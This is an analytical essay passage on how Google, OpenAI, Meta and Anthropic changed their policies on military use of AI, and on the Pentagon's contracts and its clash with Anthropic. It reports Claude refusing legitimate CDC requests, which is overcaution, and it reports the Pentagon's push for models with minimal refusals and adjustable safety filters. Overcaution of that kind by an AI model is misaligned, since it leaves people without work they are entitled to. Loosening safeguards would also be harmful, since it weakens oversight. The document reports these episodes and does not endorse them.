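The new principles did not commit Google to any military work, but it soon took some on. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with several leading AI developers, Google among them. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to generative AI, including Gemini. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the platform had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, nearly half of the department's workforce. They used it for tasks ranging from writing job descriptions to preparing reports for Congress. Google could probably have supported these tasks under its old principles too.

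Classified networks are a different matter, because the military uses them for mission planning and weapons targeting. On 27 April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract to cover them. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) gives the main terms, which come from a person familiar with the agreement:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
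- Both sides agree that the system is not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, and "should not be used for" either.
- Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The second term looks like a remnant of the 2018 ban but covers much less. The old list ruled out weapons whether or not a person controlled them, and surveillance of foreigners as well as Americans. Lawyers told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the new wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought Google would have to remove a technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He found the agreement more permissive than OpenAI's, but cautioned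 that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

Google described the arrangement as ordinary commercial access. It told Reuters that offering its standard models through an API, which lets a customer's software call a model directly, was "a responsible approach to supporting national security", and that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But that opposition is of limited use if Google can't see what a customer does with its models. Many classified systems are air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks. In a letter described in The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, employees argued that Google could not monitor the use of its models on such systems, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard.

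### What the military work was worth

If revenue explains these decisions, the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, should contain evidence of it. Alphabet's revenue was about $137 billion in 2018, $258 billion in 2021 and $350 billion in 2024.

| Work | Reported value | Share of Alphabet's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, as managers described it | $9 million | 0.007% of 2018 revenue |
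| Maven, as the business team hoped | $250 million a year | 0.2% of 2018 revenue |
| Nimbus | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | 0.5% of 2021 revenue, even if Google received it all in one year |
| Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability | Up to $9 billion among four companies over about five and a half years | 0.1% of 2024 revenue a year, if they shared it equally |
| Pentagon AI contract of 2025 | Up to $200 million | 0.06% of 2024 revenue |

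Google has not disclosed what the classified amendment is worth, but it would have to be enormous to change this conclusion. These figures are also maximums, and the Pentagon may spend much less.

Google Cloud's revenue may be a better yardstick than Alphabet's total revenue, which comes mostly from advertising, because the cloud division sells this work and its managers answer for its growth. By that measure, the simple commercial explanation fits even less well, because the work would have added a larger share to the division's revenue when Google turned it down than when Google accepted it. Google Cloud had revenue of about $5.8 billion in 2018. Maven's hoped-for $250 million a year would have added 4% to that, and JEDI's $1 billion a year would have added 17%. By 2024 the division had revenue of about $43 billion, and the full $200 million of the Pentagon's AI contract would have added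 less than 0.5%.

Under the keep-or-drop rule, the profit Google gave up on known contracts did not grow nearly fast enough to explain why it dropped the ban. Either the ban was making Google give up something beyond these contracts, or Google had come to expect smaller losses from dropping it.

### Reasons beyond the contracts

Keeping the ban could also have cost Google future business. The Pentagon has about 3.5 million staff, and people who use Gemini at work every day may get their departments to buy more of it. As an illustration, if Google earned $20 a month from each of GenAI.mil's 1.5 million daily users, that would be $360 million a year, only about 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Government work could bring in more than that from other customers. Hassabis said in his 2025 interview that working with governments also allowed the company to work with other regulated industries,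 such as banking and health care. This is the closest thing to a commercial motive that anyone senior at Google has stated in public, though he mentioned it after his point about a dangerous world.

Rivals' behaviour explains less than Google suggests. By April 2026 OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted similar terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes Google as saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium". A refusal prevents little harm if others will supply the Pentagon regardless, but Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 even though three large rivals had wanted it, so their willingness to take its place can't be what changed. By 2026, however, a refusal would have set Google apart from more than a few competitors,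 and Anthropic, the one leading developer that had refused the Pentagon's terms, had been punished for it.

That punishment is important for explaining the classified agreement. Nolan reports that Google could argue that rejecting the Pentagon's language carried significant legal and business risks, and Anthropic's experience made the argument credible. But the punishment can't explain why Google deleted the ban a year earlier. The timing of the deletion suggests that politics may have played a part. The new administration had just rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the Justice Department was asking a federal court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google therefore had much more to gain from the government's goodwill than $200 million. However, no document or witness has connected the revision to the antitrust case, and companies court new presidents for many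 reasons.

Google also had to repair its reputation with the Pentagon. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven, and worried that it might back out again. A supplier that wants long contracts has a reason to remove a public list of work it might refuse.

A sincere change of view is also plausible. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 persuaded many people in the technology industry that refusing to work with democratic armies was wrong, and Hassabis's remarks are consistent with that. One later decision suggests that Google still had scruples. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to company records described in the press. Officially, it cited a lack of resources.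 Google had no written ban on weapons by then, so its managers must have had some other reason to withdraw, perhaps concern about staff or publicity, or conviction.

If so, the company may still object to building weapons but no longer object to how an army uses a general-purpose model. That position is coherent and close to a generous reading of the 2018 text. But it makes the classified agreement hard to defend by Google's own test, because nobody can weigh a use's benefits against its risks without knowing what the use is.

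### What staff could do in 2018 and 2026

The expected cost of dropping the ban had clearly fallen, and most of the fall was in what employees could do about it.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 4,000 | More than 600 on the day of signing, about 1,000 a week later |
| Rough share of Alphabet's workforce | 1 in 20 | 1 in 180 |
| What staff wanted | Cancel Maven and refuse future military work | Refuse classified AI work |
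| Resignations | About a dozen by May | At least four named people by October, and others whom the press did not name |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse and published the ban | Google signed |

The shares are based on Alphabet's headcounts of about 85,000 in early 2018 and 183,000 at the end of 2024. They probably exaggerate the decline in employee opposition, because the 2026 letter circulated mainly among AI and cloud staff. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had never heard of the letter or the agreement, because Google had not announced either internally. The totals also don't reflect the signatories' seniority. The Next Web counted more than 20 directors and vice presidents among them.

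The employees who opposed the Pentagon deal had little time to gather support. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported their letter on 27 April. Google and the Pentagon signed at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The employees were also asking Google to turn down a powerful customer in the middle of negotiations, whereas the 2018 protesters had months to persuade it to give up a small contract.

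A former employee who resigned over Maven gave Nolan two further reasons. Google had learned from that revolt and made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Engineers had also become easier to replace. In 2018, an employee who threatened to leave could expect several job offers, and a manager who lost ten such people had trouble replacing them. Fortune (2023) cites a count of about 200,000 American technology workers laid off in the year to April 2023, a year in which Google cut 12,000 jobs. Companies now hope that AI will do some of the engineering. Google had also shown that it would punish protest when it dismissed dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus.

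The best AI researchers, though, are in greater demand than ever. Turner therefore focused on the few people Google could not easily lose, above all its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an oversight body, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never gave Turner a verdict. He believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to resign, and infers from its weak terms that Dean did not. He is guessing about private conversations, and nobody has tested his theory. Even when staff could not change management's mind, they could still make Google look unreliable to its customer. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its legal case against the Pentagon, and The New York Times reported that Google employees' involvement in the case had added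 to officials' doubts about Google.

Turner left on 9 June 2026. René Mayrhofer, a senior figure in Android security, announced his resignation the same month in *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*, in which he accused Google's management of losing its moral compass. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) reports that he objected to the company's growing military ties and its retreat from environmental and ethical commitments. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Liguori, who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, by taking sick leave and holiday.

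Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and usage policies and gives staff ways to raise concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Kirsch said the oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for classified and military work.

The resignations came at a bad time for Google, though it is hard to say how much they hurt. When Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August to become its chairman, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) listed the earlier resignations alongside delayed models and the loss of several top researchers to competitors. Fortune (2026) also treats the fight over defence contracts as one of several strains. Google did not reopen the agreement in response.

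Some of DeepMind's London staff are now trying to get a promise that management can't delete on its own. On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to order a ballot, according to WIRED reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the vote would cover about 1,200 people, and that organisers want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that automates killing. Unlike the 2018 principles, such an agreement would have a second party with a reason to enforce it. But even if the unions win, British law will oblige Google to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, so they would have to persuade it to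 discuss the right to refuse military work.

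## OpenAI's and Meta's bans on military use

Google's ban covered weapons and some surveillance but always allowed other military work. OpenAI and Meta originally banned all military use. OpenAI deleted its ban in January 2024. Meta kept its ban in the licence for its Llama models, but in November 2024 it exempted the United States government and its contractors, and it has since exempted a growing number of US allies.

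### The words OpenAI removed

OpenAI's ban was part of its usage policy, which the company rewrote on 10 January 2024.

| Subject | Before 10 January 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Banned "military and warfare" | No mention |
| Weapons | Banned "weapons development" | Banned using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Harm in general | Banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Banned using the service "to harm yourself or others" |

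OpenAI slightly broadened its rule on weapons, to cover using them as well as developing them, and removed its rule on armed forces. It did not announce the change, which The Intercept reported the same week in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others", but would not say whether that one ruled out all military use. The old wording was easier to apply, because it is easier to recognise an army than to decide what counts as harm.

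In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI still describes the January 2024 revision only as making the policy clearer and adding guidance for particular services. This is a clear case of silent revision, because the changelog doesn't mention that OpenAI dropped the ban.

Felix later gave a more specific reason. OpenAI was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in a statement quoted by Verdict it said it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such projects. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that its work with the Pentagon could go ahead. Unclear wording is an innocent reason to change a policy, and it is partly convincing here, because protecting networks from hackers harms few people and OpenAI raised the problem more than a year before it won a large Pentagon contract. But OpenAI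 could have fixed the wording by adding one sentence that permitted defensive cybersecurity. It instead lifted the ban for every army and for every purpose that did not involve weapons or direct harm.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new wording left room for the company to support military operations as long as the work was not weapons development, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, thought the company had moved from a clear ban towards judging whether a use was legal.

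Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, before OpenAI removed its ban on military use. Microsoft confirmed that it offered the service to the government that year under its own terms, but did not confirm when the Pentagon got access. OpenAI declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce the ban against the military. If the WIRED report is right, the Pentagon was already testing the models despite the ban, and removing the ban made OpenAI's written policy match what was happening.

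### From cybersecurity to classified networks

OpenAI did not move straight from the deletion to the battlefield. It took on military work in steps over more than two years.

| Date | Step | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Microsoft and the data company Palantir offer services that include GPT-4 to US defence and intelligence agencies | Use in classified environments |
| December 2024 | Partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker | Better systems for defending against drones |
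| June 2025 | Prototype contract with the Pentagon | Up to $200 million |
| February 2026 | Agreements covering GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and then classified networks | All lawful uses, with some limits on the classified work |
| March 2026 | Amendment to the classified agreement | Stricter wording on domestic surveillance |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT arrives on GenAI.mil | Unclassified work |

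Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reports the August 2024 step and points out that such partnerships can hide OpenAI's part in government work, because another firm appears as the main contractor.

That October, OpenAI (2024) described a formal review for national security projects. Its examples were mild, including logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. The Anduril partnership followed six weeks later. OpenAI described the partnership as defensive because the systems were meant to protect American personnel from drone attacks, and said it complied with the ban on harming others. That reading of the ban was defensible, but it depended on a distinction between defence and attack that OpenAI later gave up.

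OpenAI's June 2025 contract with the Pentagon was for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", and the Pentagon paid $2 million at the start, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025). The Pentagon soon signed similar contracts with Google, Anthropic and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes paperwork, released to reporters, in which all four companies agreed, besides selling software, to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, receive briefings on military missions, and join simulated exercises. The stated areas of work included autonomous systems.

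By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "all lawful uses", a standard that lets the law, not the supplier, set the limits. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate offering ChatGPT on GenAI.mil under these terms. OpenAI accepted them, but supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses, which could still refuse some requests. Google and xAI had agreed earlier and removed some of their models' restrictions. OpenAI's employees could not stop the deal, but the company may have kept the refusals partly to avoid angering them.

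ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join the Pentagon's platform until 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a product for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including routine tasks such as filling out travel forms. Much of this work would probably be allowed under a ban on harm, but not under the old ban on military use.

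### The limits on classified work

On 27 February 2026, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed over limits on use, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks. Altman admitted that the timing looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In a memo quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026), he told staff that he wanted to do the right thing rather than "the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous".

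The next day OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also announced three red lines, which prohibit more than the published contract wording does.

| Red line | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
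| No high-stakes automated decisions | Applies to decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules |
| No mass domestic surveillance | Barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; the March amendment bars intentional domestic surveillance |

The text therefore forbids little on weapons and automated decisions that other rules did not already forbid. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not widen its permission by rewriting its own policy. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon directive on testing autonomous weapons, but not for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that decides when a human must be in control. Unpublished clauses may fill that gap.

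OpenAI's technical controls may restrain the Pentagon more than the contract's wording does. The company runs the models in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the users. Google agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon, which the contract does not allow. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has to work without a connection, but a model in a data centre can still help choose what the drone attacks.

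Outsiders also can't tell what OpenAI's staff could do if they saw a breach. The February paperwork allows the company's engineers to work in combatant commands, which run military operations, but the government redacted the entire section headed "System Oversight". OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Altman told employees that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to CNBC reporting cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

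### The protests and the amendment

Public criticism focused on surveillance. The original clause could have allowed the Pentagon to buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers and analyse them in bulk. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. A declassified intelligence report from 2022 and disclosures by Senator Ron Wyden had already shown that she was wrong. According to The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure*, some users stopped using ChatGPT in protest, though it gives no number.

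On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment to its Pentagon contract that bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The company also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) noted that the two sides had reportedly not signed the amendment as of 3 March.

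The amendment was a real concession because it addressed purchased data, which critics had complained about. But it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. American agencies have long argued that they may lawfully collect citizens' messages while targeting foreigners, which they call incidental collection. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the NSA at all, though he helped found a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Alan Rozenshtein, who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, thought only publishing the contract could settle such questions. OpenAI has published extracts, and Mulligan told one critic that she had no obligation to share more.

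### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The public version of ChatGPT refuses requests to rank targets for an airstrike. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (8 September 2026) reported that a contract document required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates".

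The Intercept had obtained an updated version of the 2025 agreement, numbered P00003, through a freedom of information lawsuit limited to final contracts. Nothing marked the document as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had rejected the phrase when the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, and that the final contract did not contain it. The government's account changed. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed to reporters that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no firm date. A Pentagon official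 offered to explain how the mistake had happened, then stopped replying.

The documents and the denials together show that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording, but they do not show that OpenAI agreed to it. The signed page from 6 February would prove agreement only if the P00003 that OpenAI accepted had the same text as the one the government released, which both sides deny. OpenAI's account is plausible, because contract numbers often stay the same while lawyers exchange drafts. But a government lawyer had checked and confirmed the document before withdrawing the confirmation, and neither side gave The Intercept the final text.

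The Pentagon's denial is also narrower than OpenAI's. The Pentagon said that the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract, which would be true even if an earlier version had contained the phrase and since been replaced. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading about mission models, and the government redacted everything under that heading.

Even a signed clause would not show how dangerous the model was, because developers can lower a refusal rate either by stopping a model from rejecting harmless questions about ammunition storage or by letting it answer requests it should reject. Khlaaf, who has also worked at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". OpenAI had said in February that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off". If it did strike out the Pentagon's wording, it kept that promise even though its customer wanted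 something else, and it could easily prove this by releasing the final clause.

### Meta's exception

OpenAI can cut off a customer who breaks its rules because its models run on servers that it or a partner controls. Meta gave up that power when it released Llama's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Its licence forbids using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but Meta can't watch what people do with their own copies.

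On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its terms, but it could do little else.

Three days later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta said similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could use it too. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

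The ChatBIT story probably affected how Meta presented the exception more than whether it made one. The announcement looked like a reply to the story, and Clegg argued that American models needed to stay ahead of China's. But the announcement also named more than a dozen companies, some of which already had projects under way. Oracle, for instance, was using Llama to help technicians search aircraft maintenance documents. Meta could hardly have arranged all of this in the three days after the story.

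ChatBIT shows how little the ban could achieve, since a military that ignores Meta's licence can use Llama anyway. The ban restrained only users who respect licences, above all American agencies and their contractors, and Meta then exempted them. The harm that the ban prevented (d in the keep-or-drop rule) may therefore have been small in the case of China's army, but not necessarily in the case of armies that would have obeyed it.

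Meta kept its prohibition on military use when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, so armies outside the exempted countries still don't have permission to use the model.

### Deletion compared with exception

Meta was more open about its change than OpenAI. It told the public who could now use Llama and limited the change to particular governments, whereas OpenAI removed its rule for everyone and said the revision was for clarity. But Meta's licence is now misleading when read alone, because it still contains a ban that no longer applies to some of the world's most powerful armed forces. OpenAI's policy did not have this problem after January 2024, because the company had removed the rule from the text.

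OpenAI has since moved towards Meta's method. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) required the company's approval for any national security or intelligence purpose. The version in force since 20 November 2026 also requires approval for law enforcement purposes and lets OpenAI grant particular partners "case-by-case exceptions" to other restrictions. This time the changelog mentions national security.

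OpenAI's weapons ban has meanwhile grown to cover procurement as well as development and use, and it now names conventional weapons. Yet in July 2026 OpenAI published principles for national security work that do not rule out targeting or offensive military operations. The principles require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human decision about each action. They also drop the distinction between offensive and defensive operations, which had made the Anduril partnership easy to defend, on the grounds that the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose. The new clause provides the exception OpenAI needs to allow help with targeting while banning weapons use.

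The principles are more detailed than anything OpenAI had published before on the subject, and they rule out mass domestic surveillance, war crimes and systems that choose and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the Pentagon contract is consistent with them. The company expects its decisions on individual projects to build up like case law. But its promise to share those precedents covers only its own staff, so outsiders won't know how many exceptions OpenAI has made or how large they are.

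### Small contracts and larger stakes

The known military revenue is too small to explain OpenAI's decisions by itself. The Intercept reports that the 2025 contract runs for two years. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million evenly over that term, OpenAI would receive $100 million a year, about 0.5% of the more than $20 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by the end of 2025. The $2 million paid at the start is about 0.01% of that revenue. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, which suggests that OpenAI has received far less than the $200 million ceiling.

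The same $100 million would have been a larger share of OpenAI's revenue in January 2024, adding 5% to an annualised total of around $2 billion. As far as the public record shows, no such contract was on offer then, but a young company could reasonably have expected one and removed an obstacle to it in advance.

Future sales could be larger. If GenAI.mil earned OpenAI $360 million a year, as in the illustration for Google, that would be 1.8% of OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025. But OpenAI has to share the platform with Google and xAI. Classified work offered a better opportunity, since Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had been the only AI developer cleared for the military's classified systems until it fell out with the military.

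OpenAI also had reasons besides sales to want the government's goodwill. It was raising money for enormous data centres, which need power and permits, and it had just seen the Pentagon threaten Anthropic's business with other customers. In February 2026, these reasons could easily have mattered more to OpenAI than a $100 million contract. They do much less to explain the deletion of its ban in January 2024, a year before President Trump returned to office and before OpenAI had announced its largest data-centre plans. Meta's exception also came too early to be a response to Trump's victory, since Clegg announced it the day before the election.

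Competition seems to have affected opinion inside OpenAI. Albergotti reports that some employees wanted the military to have ChatGPT so that Grok would not gain an advantage. The argument is that refusing the work prevents no harm if a rival will do it anyway, and that the rival may do it less carefully. This argument can be sincere, and it had some basis here because xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms and loosened its model. OpenAI gave a related reason for the classified agreement. It said it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies, and that it had asked for all of them to get the same terms.

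Meta had even less direct revenue at stake, because it gives Llama away. But the exception made American contractors more likely to build on Llama than on a competitor's model. It also helped Meta respond to politicians who wanted to restrict open models because China could use them, since Meta could now say that the American military benefited too. In May 2025, Meta also announced a partnership with Anduril to make headsets for soldiers, which, unlike Llama, would not be free.

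## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic also relaxed its rules for the military, and until early 2026 its record looked much like OpenAI's. Then it refused to drop its last two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

### How Anthropic opened Claude to the military

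In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence. It said its other restrictions would stay, including those on weapons and malicious cyber operations. That November it partnered with Palantir and Amazon's cloud division to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies for classified work. It also built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which the Pentagon began using through partners' platforms in March 2025.

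The exceptions grew, and by January 2026 the policy for companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The fullest account of these exceptions is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the government. Few readers of the 2024 announcement would have expected it to permit offensive cyber operations, though Anthropic could argue that a lawful attack on an enemy's network is not "malicious". Like Meta, Anthropic made exceptions for particular customers and left its general policy in place.

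The remaining limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. Claude Gov's monitoring system scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the system can't block anything. Training still shapes how the model responds, but no technical control enforces the usage policy.

For a long time these limits hardly hurt Anthropic. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

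### What the 2025 contracts were for

Anthropic's agreement matched those that Google, OpenAI and xAI signed that summer. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork, many of them heavily redacted, in which the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis for the AI tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

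Anthropic had therefore already agreed to help the Pentagon fight wars. Its later dispute was about two particular uses, so it was much narrower than Google's 2018 argument with its staff over whether to do such work at all.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its remaining restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Letting Anthropic keep its limits would then have required an exception to that order.

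Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. The emails became public at the end of June. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over who decides how the military uses advanced AI. The tone was mostly polite. On 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise.

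Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, he said that Claude could not yet be trusted to select and attack targets by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. This is an engineering claim that might stop being true as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not anticipate. For example, an agency that lawfully acquires the location records of a million people could never have hired enough analysts to study each person, but a model could do the work cheaply. If he is right, a contract that allows every lawful use would allow this kind of surveillance.

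The Pentagon's main argument was that Anthropic's limits were undemocratic. Elected officials make the laws that bind the armed forces and answer to voters for how they use those forces. A supplier that adds its own rules to the law gains a share of the power to decide what the military does, and nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

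Michael added practical arguments. In his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander in the middle of an operation may not have time to call. In 2025, Claude had also refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

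After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. This incident seems to have alarmed the Pentagon most. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation abroad "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

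Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, states a more moderate version of the Pentagon's position. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that commanders can't plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses.

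The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual missions, but weaker against one that sets fixed limits, because the Pentagon can read those limits before it signs and can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But someone still has to interpret a fixed limit, for example by deciding how much human supervision makes a weapon no longer autonomous. The phone call that Michael described would have given Anthropic a part in such decisions.

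### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second implies that the government needs it.

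Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The justification came later, in a four-page risk memo by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here," so a compromise may still have been possible. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

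### Two laws and two rulings

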